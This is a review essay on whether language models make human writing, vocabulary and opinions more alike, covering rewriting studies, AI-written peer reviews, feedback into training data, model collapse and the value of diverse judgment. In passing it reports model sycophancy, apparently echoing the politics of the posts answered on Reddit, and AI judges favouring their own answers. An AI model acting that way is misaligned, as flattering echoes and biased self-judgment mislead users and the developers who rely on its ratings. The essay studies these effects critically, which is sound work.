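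The variance fell after rewriting in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction reported in the main text, and ten of those falls were statistically significant. The variance rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, but this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes the whole study as showing that language models "are making writing styles more similar". The tests support this for texts that people give to a model and accept unchanged. How far writing in general has converged depends on how often people do this and how much of the model's output they keep, which the time series don't measure.

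Rewriting also made the writers' personal traits harder to detect. The researchers trained classifiers to guess these traits from congressional speeches, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts, then tested them on rewritten versions of the same texts. The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell by about six points on average. This drop is substantial because the classifiers were not much better than chance on the original texts. For political party, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Random guessing would have scored 0.49, so the classifiers lost about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing.

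After rewriting, the classifiers more often labeled the writer a Democrat, a man or an older person. Some clues survived, such as the link between neuroticism and words for negative emotions, but the link between gender and those words largely vanished. However, the classifiers were trained only on original texts, so if rewriting replaces some clues with others, a classifier trained on rewritten texts might recover part of the lost accuracy.

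Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models preserved the texts' meaning, since 87 percent of the rewrites had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a grammar edit had changed a text's conclusion, and a rewrite with that kind of change can still score above 0.95.

### The spread of words that AI favours

Many researchers look for AI's influence in particular words and habits of style, which are much easier to count than the differences between whole texts. Bestvater and colleagues counted several of them on pages published since ChatGPT's release:

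| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| AI-favoured words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Use of the AI-favoured words doubled within a year and then levelled off, even though the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship went on to more than double. Em dashes became more common only later. A plausible reason is that each generation of models writes differently. If so, a word list based on one generation will underestimate the influence of the next.

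Some of these habits appear across languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. The model overused verbs with roughly that meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

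Juzek then tracked the 20 content words that the model most overused in each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while the use of words that the model and journalists used equally often fell by 4.5 percent. Some of the overused words had already been rising slowly before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sites in the collection may have changed from year to year. Juzek therefore avoids strong claims about cause, and adds that the result doesn't imply that languages are becoming more similar overall.

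AI-style words in speech are better evidence that people have absorbed them than the same words in articles, because a writer can paste in a chatbot's text without adopting its vocabulary. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found these words becoming more frequent in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers may write out a talk in advance, perhaps with AI. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to exclude scripted speech by analysing 737,083 hours of podcasts that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation.

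The researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage of other words that had followed a similar path before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent higher than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. It then fell to 15 percent below the expected level, which suggests that a shared habit of speech can fade within a couple of years. The decline began around the middle of 2024, when OpenAI made GPT-4o free and "delve" was becoming known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less common.

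Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. This shows that people pick up words from chatbots, at least briefly. People also pick up words from each other, and no participants played with a human partner, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots influence people more than other people do. A chatbot may matter more mainly because it repeats the same vocabulary to millions of people.

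### Why shared words are weak evidence of shared thought

People can use the same word, such as "emphasize", to argue opposite sides. The spread of a rare word can also make texts more varied. If 2 percent of texts contain "delve", the chance that exactly one of two random texts contains it is about 4 percent. If 10 percent do, the chance is 18 percent. This chance begins to fall only when more than half of texts contain the word. Vocabulary can still become more uniform if "delve" replaces a range of alternatives, such as "explore", "examine" and "look into", but counting one word won't show this.

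The changes also affect only a small share of the words in a text. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared about 30,000 English news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. AI-style words rose from 0.23 to 0.35 percent of content words, or one extra word in every two or three articles. None of their three measures of vocabulary diversity showed a meaningful loss, and one showed a clear gain. But these measures depend on how often each article repeats its own words, so they could miss a tendency for different articles to use the same words.

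### AI-written peer reviews

Peer reviews show judgments more directly, because reviewers must score a paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. An earlier analysis using the detector Pangram had classified 21 percent of the conference's 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. According to the researchers, the conference had prohibited AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see reviewers' names, so reviewers had good reason to be careful.

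The comparison covers about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as human and one as AI-generated. According to the paper's abstract, scores in the AI reviews were a full point higher on average, but the averages in the paper's results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3 points.

Human and AI reviews also stressed different criteria. Human reviews were 32 percent more likely to list clarity as a strength and 58 percent more likely to list it as a weakness. AI reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to comment on scalability, meaning whether a method would work on larger problems.

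Because both sets of reviews cover the same papers, differences in the papers' quality can't explain the results, but differences between reviewers might. Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient, or care less about clear writing, than those who write their own. The study also used AI models to identify which reviews were AI-generated and which criteria each one mentioned, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could itself introduce correlations.

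The study shows a shift from human to AI-generated reviews, which could increase variety for now. If AI reviews raise matters that people neglect, a paper with one human and one AI review faces a wider range of criteria than a paper with two human reviews. When 21 percent of reviews are AI-generated, two randomly chosen reviews would both be AI-generated only about 4 percent of the time. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, most of any loss of variety would therefore come later, as the AI share rose.

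### Political arguments on Reddit

In political debate, style and opinion may have moved in different directions. For *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release to the three months after it. To account for seasonal patterns, they compared this with the change over the same months a year earlier.

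The researchers scored each comment's politics from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counted as liberal and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning people moved 0.003 points further in the liberal direction than the previous year's pattern would predict, and comments by conservative-leaning people moved about as far in the conservative direction. Scores cluster so closely around zero that, by the researchers' calculation, this change would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Measures of hostility and toxicity fell slightly in both groups.

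To investigate AI's role, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's 2019 detector and labelled the 30 percent of comments it rated least human as AI-assisted. These moved further than other replies towards the politics of the post they answered. Their writers therefore sounded more partisan when replying to their own side and more moderate when replying to the other, and the first effect was larger. The researchers interpret this as sycophancy. If so, the model was echoing the post, which may not match the user's own opinion.

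The detector is too unreliable to support much of this. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being written by a human, even though nine of the 12 months of data came before ChatGPT's release. Comments also averaged just 34 words, which gave the detector little to analyse. The comments labelled as AI-assisted were longer and more predictable, so the results may reflect a style of writing that existed before ChatGPT.

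The comparison year creates another problem, because the United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release and none in late 2021. Wang and colleagues found no similar polarization when they repeated the analysis with earlier starting dates, including one three weeks before the release. But hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were adapting to the politer tone of AI comments, though the end of the election campaign could also have calmed the forum.

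A change of subject can also look like a change of position on their scale. A liberal who writes more about gun violence after a shooting scores as more liberal even if their opinions haven't changed. The researchers caution that the results show what people posted, not what they believed.

If the polarization is real, it is compatible with the evidence of converging style. Political opponents could write in an increasingly similar, polite way while their positions move further apart. Similarly, writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seemed both more extreme and more alike.

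### Tracing the changes to a training stage

Researchers can't tell from changes in published text which training stage was responsible, but they have proposed several. Sourati and colleagues blame both initial training on common patterns of language and the tastes of the people who rate answers. Juzek lists a shared post-training stage and the dominance of English in training text among possible reasons for the similarities across languages. Wang and colleagues suggest preference tuning, because it rewards agreeable answers. None of these studies tested its explanation by comparing versions of a model.

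Word counts could provide such a test. Researchers could use an open model family with published intermediate versions, such as Olmo 3, to identify which words a model already overuses after SFT and which it begins to overuse only after preference tuning. If the words from preference tuning spread faster in human writing and speech, preference tuning would be a likelier cause. The test would work only if the open model's word use resembled that of the assistants people use. It would also have to account for people deliberately avoiding words they associate with AI, which may partly explain why "delve" declined.

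Researchers would need different data to find out whether writers changed their minds, since even someone who writes without AI may have taken an opinion from a chatbot months earlier. They could survey the same people repeatedly and, with their permission, link the answers to their posts and chatbot histories.

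## Feedback from users' text and ratings into the next models

If AI makes people's writing and tastes more alike, the next models could be less varied from the start because they are trained on both. Material that AI wrote or influenced already enters training data in several ways, but nobody has shown that users becoming more alike has made a later model less varied.

### Three routes back into training

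The largest route for this feedback is web text, which developers use to pretrain base models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of this text. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. For pages only in English, they estimate 33 percent, more than three times the Pew Research Center's figure of 10 percent for July. Their estimate is probably higher because they included edited text and corrected for AI writing that detectors miss.

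The share of AI text in training data may be quite different from its share of the web. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central ones. A developer who favours well-known sources would therefore collect less of it. But some developers add AI text deliberately. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examines ways to have models rephrase web pages into structured training text.

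Most AI text on the web presumably comes from preference-tuned assistants, so training on it can pass the effects of that tuning to new base models. A base model trained on the 2026 web has already learned from such text, so comparing it with its own tuned version would miss part of the effect of preference tuning.

Existing models can also shape new ones more directly, through AI-written example answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers use existing models to generate examples for SFT and to label preferences. A new model trained on this data can end up with the same narrow range of answers as the models that produced it, as Karouzos and colleagues suspect happened with Olmo 3 Think. This process doesn't depend on users' habits, so it could make models more alike even if people's writing stayed just as varied.

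The remaining route is people's ratings. Raters may use a model while they work, or long exposure to AI may have changed what they like. The evidence for the first is much better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from paid online workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed answers written by AI, and six of those 44 had kept some in their data without any special treatment. However, the survey was about written answers. Choosing between two answers takes less effort, so raters have less reason to use a model for it.

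Suggestions from a model can also change judgments people make themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes of quotations from community discussions. In the main part of the experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about COVID-19 and vaccines, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. People who worked without help chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked for the same quotations. People who could see GPT-4's labels chose 81 to 87 percent of them, whether or not the researchers said the suggestions came from AI.

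The suggestions also made people agree with one another more. All five annotators chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Unassisted annotators found one theme, basing decisions about vaccination on data, in 4 quotations, while a group that saw suggestions found it in 19. Anyone using the second set of labels would draw a different conclusion about what mattered to the community. The annotators had to identify themes rather than state preferences, so the experiment shows how AI could contaminate preference data but doesn't measure how often it does.

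AI models influence some preference data by design. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset labelled by people and by more than a dozen AI models and agents, and its guideline for the human annotators mentions the use of language models. AI judges tend to favour their own answers, partly because of the style, but using many judges should dilute the bias of any one of them. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting the answers of Llama 3.1 8B in a different style reduced its measured self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percent. The 70-billion-parameter version started at only 3.3 percent, so the problem may be small for strong judges.

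It is much less clear whether AI has changed people's tastes. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that readers tended to prefer model-revised scientific texts, especially for their clarity and excitement. But preference tuning trains models to write what raters like, so readers would probably prefer the revised texts even if their tastes had never changed. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would randomly give people different assistants for several months and then ask everyone to judge the same pairs of answers.

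### Counting the same belief twice

Users' beliefs can also feed back into models. Suppose many users tell an assistant that a policy will work, and it learns this view from them. When it later tells one of them that the policy will probably work, that user mistakes the answer for an independent second opinion and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from the user's increased confidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this double counting can fix a whole population on a false belief.

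In their mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. The user then combines all of their own measurements with the assistant's latest estimate, while the assistant combines the estimates of all the users. More confident estimates count for more, but each side discounts the other's stated confidence according to how much it trusts the other. Lock-in occurs if

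(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where

- N is the number of agents, including the assistant, so N − 1 is the number of users;
- λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated belief, which represents how strongly it learns from users;
- λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's stated belief.

A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. With 100 users and one assistant, N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold.

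The threshold is the point at which old evidence returns to the assistant at full strength and the assistant counts it as new. If the assistant holds one unit of confidence in an estimate, each of the 100 users adds 0.1 units to their own confidence. The assistant then counts a tenth of each user's addition, for a total of one unit. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units return, and after ten rounds 12 percent of the original unit is left. If both are 0.11, 1.21 units return, and after ten rounds the original unit has grown to 6.7.

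Above the threshold, this recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate and soon have little effect on the group's estimate. Qiu and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value at or below the threshold, and that it has zero probability of doing so above the threshold.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because a "false" belief here is any estimate that isn't exactly right. The average of 100 independent measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one, so a group could lock in an estimate that is very nearly true. The danger is greater if people begin with a shared misconception, which the model excludes by assuming their errors are independent.

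Users come to agree both above and below the threshold. Below it, they agree because they all approach the truth. The threshold determines only whether they can still correct a shared error, and questions of taste or value may have no true answer to approach.

With a billion users, even tiny weights could satisfy the condition, but λ₁ probably shrinks as the number of users grows. If the assistant gave all of its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the assistant's judgment more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people work against lock-in. They don't estimate either weight for a real assistant, so the theorem shows that lock-in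 is possible but not that it is happening.

### A simulated community and a year of real chats

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority that read the group's opinions and stated its own, and the agents then revised theirs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, two opposing camps with a combined average near 0.5 merged at around 0.9 within 200 rounds.

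The instructions probably caused much of this convergence. They told the authority to choose one of the opinions already in the group, which discouraged new ideas. They also told the agents to take an "unambiguous stance", which discouraged moderate opinions. The agents received no new evidence about the topic. Real assistants often give balanced answers on politics, so a real feedback loop might make people's views more moderate instead.

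The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. They had a model extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages tended to be in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

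| Comparison | Variety of value-laden concepts in users' messages |
|---|---|
| Over the year, with GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) |
| Over the year, with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| At each of three changes of model version | Trend turned downwards (p < 0.05) |
| Same heavy users, after version changes | Fell, but possibly by chance (p = 0.07) |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety may have risen in some cases because people were discovering more uses for a versatile tool. Their main evidence for a feedback loop is the downturns at version changes, since gradual social trends shouldn't change direction on those dates. But the downturns are less consistent than they appear in the table. At the last GPT-3.5 update, four of the five other measures of variety showed no significant decline.

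The pattern could also have arisen because new versions attracted different people, or people with different tasks. Users may have divided their work differently between the two models, and GPT-4 data are missing for four months. To rule out changes in the mix of users, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent over time. Variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main analysis included just 181 people.

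Even a real effect of the new versions wouldn't establish the feedback loop, because a new model might draw more requests for certain tasks just by being better at them, without having learned anything from its users' beliefs. The researchers could not observe what OpenAI had used to train each version. Their measure also captures the subjects people raise, not the positions they take. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and call for randomized experiments.

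### Model collapse and what happens when human text remains

Repeatedly training models on text written by earlier models can reduce variety, even without preference tuning or any change in users. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a series of models, each trained on text written by the one before it. They call the resulting decline "model collapse". It begins in the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and views.

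The main cause of model collapse is sampling. Suppose a view appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the view is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the view is missing from the training data of the successor and all later models. With 10,000 texts, the chance falls to less than one in 20,000. Errors in learning can add to the loss. In late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

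Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity on real text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The model trained on real articles scored 34. When later generations of the model trained only on the previous generation's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

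Later generations of the model produced more text that the first model would have given a high probability, which fits a loss of variety. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, so part of the change was new error. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have narrowed the output more than ordinary random sampling would.

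The most influential reply is that new AI text joins the human text on the web rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. A model that only estimates an average illustrates why. Suppose the first estimate, from real data, has a squared error of 1, and each new batch of AI data is as large as the original. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, and the tenth model's error is 10. If the batches accumulate, the kth model's new batch makes up 1/k of its data, so it adds an error of 1/k². The tenth model's error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55, although only a tenth of its data is real. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, and *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name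 from this limit.

This result limits a model's average error but doesn't guarantee that rare views keep their share. It also assumes that AI text differs from its training data only by chance, whereas preference tuning deliberately changes what a model writes. Suppose one in every 1,000 human texts expresses a view that tuned models never express. The view's share of the pool falls to 0.76 per 1,000 texts if AI writes 24 percent of them, and to 0.5 if AI writes half. The view survives as long as developers keep the human texts, but it makes up a smaller share of each new model's training data.

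*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that when synthetic text differs systematically from real text, training on it generally leaves a model worse than training on the same amount of real data would, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the apparent conflict with the accumulation result is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers call any loss compared with real data a collapse, while others reserve the word for error that grows without limit. Training on a mixture of real and synthetic text could make a model worse than training on real data without causing its error to grow without limit.

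Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues consider a catastrophic fall in quality unlikely, because real developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. In a simple model from the original research, a dataset as large as all public text would last for trillions of generations before only one outcome was left. They expect models to lose some rare material, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. This question matters more for homogenization, and the theorems about average error don't resolve it.

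Theorists have since refined both positions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the old data protects sufficiently well-behaved models from collapse, but that others can still collapse severely. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies repeated estimates of a bell-shaped distribution. In this setting, any fixed share of real data prevents collapse, as does a share that falls towards zero slowly enough, but estimates improve more slowly with less real data. Experiments with an image generator were consistent with this theory.

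Neither paper tested a commercial chatbot. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on AI and the creative economy, describes the published evidence as mixed on whether recent models have become more average. Even if their variety had clearly declined, the cause would be hard to identify, because developers change the data, size and post-training of their models at the same time.

### Which links researchers have observed

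Researchers have evidence for several links in the loop, but nobody has followed it all the way round.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI text enters web archives that developers use for training | Observed on a large scale |
| Models write example answers and label preferences for other models | Observed, as developers do it deliberately |
| AI suggestions make human labels more alike | Observed in an experiment on labelling themes |
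| Long use of AI changes which answers people prefer | Untested |
| Training on AI output makes models less varied | Observed in small models under artificial conditions |
| Repeated retraining locks in users' beliefs | Only modelled and simulated |

People can also spread AI's influence among themselves without any retraining. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this social loop from the technical loop of retraining. A community adopts some of a model's phrases and ideas, its members repeat them, and the shared language changes even if the model stays the same. Keeping old human text in the training data would protect the next model from collapse, but it would not stop this social loop.

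Researchers could test the pretraining link by training three base models of the same size on text matched for subject and quality. They would train one on web pages written before ChatGPT, one on recent pages, and one on recent pages after a detector had removed as much AI writing as possible. If the model trained on unfiltered recent pages gave less varied answers than the one trained on old pages, the newer web would be the likely cause. If the model trained on filtered pages also gave less varied answers, people's own writing might have become more uniform, though AI text that the detector missed could have the same effect.

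## What a society loses or gains when views converge

Convergence is not a harm in itself, because people become more alike when they learn the same fact as well as when they adopt the same mistake. The most general argument for variety is statistical. When people judge something independently, many of their errors cancel out, but an error from a source they all use does not.

### How shared errors weaken a crowd

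Suppose N people estimate the same quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second approaches ρ. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the bracket is about 0.101, roughly the figure for ten independent people, and increasing the group to a million would hardly lower it.

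| Correlation between errors | Independent people that 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

An assistant can make each person's estimate more accurate while making the average of their estimates less accurate. Suppose the errors of each person and the assistant are all independent, with a standard deviation of 1. If everyone moves halfway towards the assistant's answer, each person's typical error falls to 0.71. But the typical error of the average of 1,000 people rises from 0.03 to 0.5, because every estimate now contains half of the assistant's error.

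That example exaggerates the loss, since people who read the same news already share errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, their average would have a typical error of 0.32. Moving halfway towards the same assistant would raise it to 0.52, but moving halfway towards an assistant ten times as accurate would lower it to 0.17. The average improves if the assistant's typical error is less than about 0.55 times a person's and its errors are unrelated to theirs. A model trained on what people write probably shares some of their errors, so it would have to be more accurate than that.

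The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a related result about voting, now called the jury theorem. If voters choose independently between two answers and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is practically never wrong. If a quarter of them instead copy an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, the average voter's accuracy rises to 67.5 percent, but the majority's falls to about 90 percent, because the other voters can no longer outvote the assistant's mistakes.

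The theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong. If the same quarter of voters copied the same assistant, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. Independent judgment therefore protects a group from an adviser's errors only on questions where its members are right more often than not.

### Competitors who rely on the same ranking

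Sharing an adviser can also do harm when people compete for the same things. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both made their own rankings.

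To see why, imagine a committee filling two posts. After hiring the top person on its list, it can hire the second or rank the remaining candidates again the next day. Under the first condition, the new ranking gives a better second hire on average. Two firms that share an algorithm lose this benefit because both hire from the same ranking. The second condition is that whoever chooses second does better if the first choice was less accurate, since a strong candidate is then more likely to remain.

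The losses in their worked examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4 percent worse with the shared algorithm. In another with three firms, each gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. One standard model of ranking errors gives no loss. In another, with 15 candidates, the firm that chooses second does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting.

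A small average loss can still be serious for particular people. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same algorithm, half of the applicants are rejected everywhere.

Any number of people can hold the same true belief, whereas employers compete for the same job candidates. The hiring results are therefore most relevant where an assistant's users compete with each other, as when researchers look for a topic that nobody else has taken.

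### Settling a question too early

Agreement can stop people from collecting the evidence that would show they are wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this by simulating scientists who choose between an established treatment and a new one. Each scientist tests whichever treatment currently looks better and shares the results. If the new treatment is better but does badly in early tests, everyone may abandon it, and nobody gathers the data that would reveal the mistake. In the simulations, communities whose members saw all of one another's results agreed sooner than communities whose members saw only some of them, but they settled on the worse treatment more often.

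Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one 50 percent. In a trial of ten patients, there is a 17 percent chance that the new treatment cures fewer than five. If every laboratory relies on that one trial, all of them may drop the new treatment. If five laboratories run separate trials and each decides from its own results, the chance that all five get such a poor result is about one in 8,000. But some laboratories will then keep using the worse treatment for longer. Separate trials also help less when the difference between the treatments is large or the trials are big, because early results are then less likely to mislead.

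An assistant that gives every researcher the same summary of the evidence could have an effect similar to that of dense communication in Zollman's model. Another danger, described by the lock-in model, is that people may mistake their own recycled opinions for new evidence.

The largest study of AI and the range of scientific research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). They identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

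The researchers measured the range of topics by converting papers into embeddings and calculating how widely batches of them spread out. AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range than other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

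Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful. They worry that science could get stuck on a "local maximum", an explanation that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one that nobody has tried. But they acknowledge that overlapping work can help with replication and produce reliable solutions sooner.

The 4.63 percent is a difference between two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so they could cluster tightly without reducing the overall range, unless they drew researchers away from other subjects. The study can't establish that AI caused the clustering. Preference tuning can explain little of it, because most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning.

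### The case for different ways of thinking

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that the loss could extend beyond topics and opinions to ways of reasoning. In their example, Menominee children in the United States often group animals that share a habitat or depend on one another, while European-American children tend to use biological categories. A group that can do both may notice connections that either approach alone would miss. Sourati and colleagues fear that people who let the same few models reason for them will lose such differences.

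Sourati and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people come to understand a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion about it, and on Lu Hong and Scott Page's research into group problem-solving. If everyone searches for a solution in the same way, they all get stuck in the same place, while someone with a different method may be able to go further. Sourati and colleagues write that diverse groups "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, but Hong and Page's title makes the weaker claim that they "can". A diverse group may still fail to solve a problem if all its members are bad at it.

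Relying on one style of reasoning can do harm even if that style usually works. Sourati and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule. It took four times as long to learn the correct labels when it reasoned step by step, because it applied the rule to the exceptions too.

Differences in language can also carry useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease may begin to leave out small words and repeat themselves, and a doctor could miss these early signs if an assistant had corrected them. People who don't use AI may change too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati told Grimmett that someone surrounded by people who speak and think in a certain way would feel pressure to do the same.

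Experiments support the claim that AI makes texts and ideas more alike. The evidence on reasoning is weaker, because much of it compares models with people, which doesn't show that people have begun to reason like models. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on reasoning among their open questions. They also accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate.

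### Convergence on better-supported beliefs

If AI talks someone out of a false belief, that person's views become more like those of people who never held it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, or about eight minutes, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The reduction in the first experiment had not faded two months later.

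In 2026 *Science* warned readers about errors in the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which belief still fell by about 20 percent among the 2,044 people in the main analyses. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

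Later studies also found reductions, though generally smaller ones:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recorded a fall of 10 points, whether they described the model as an AI or as an expert.
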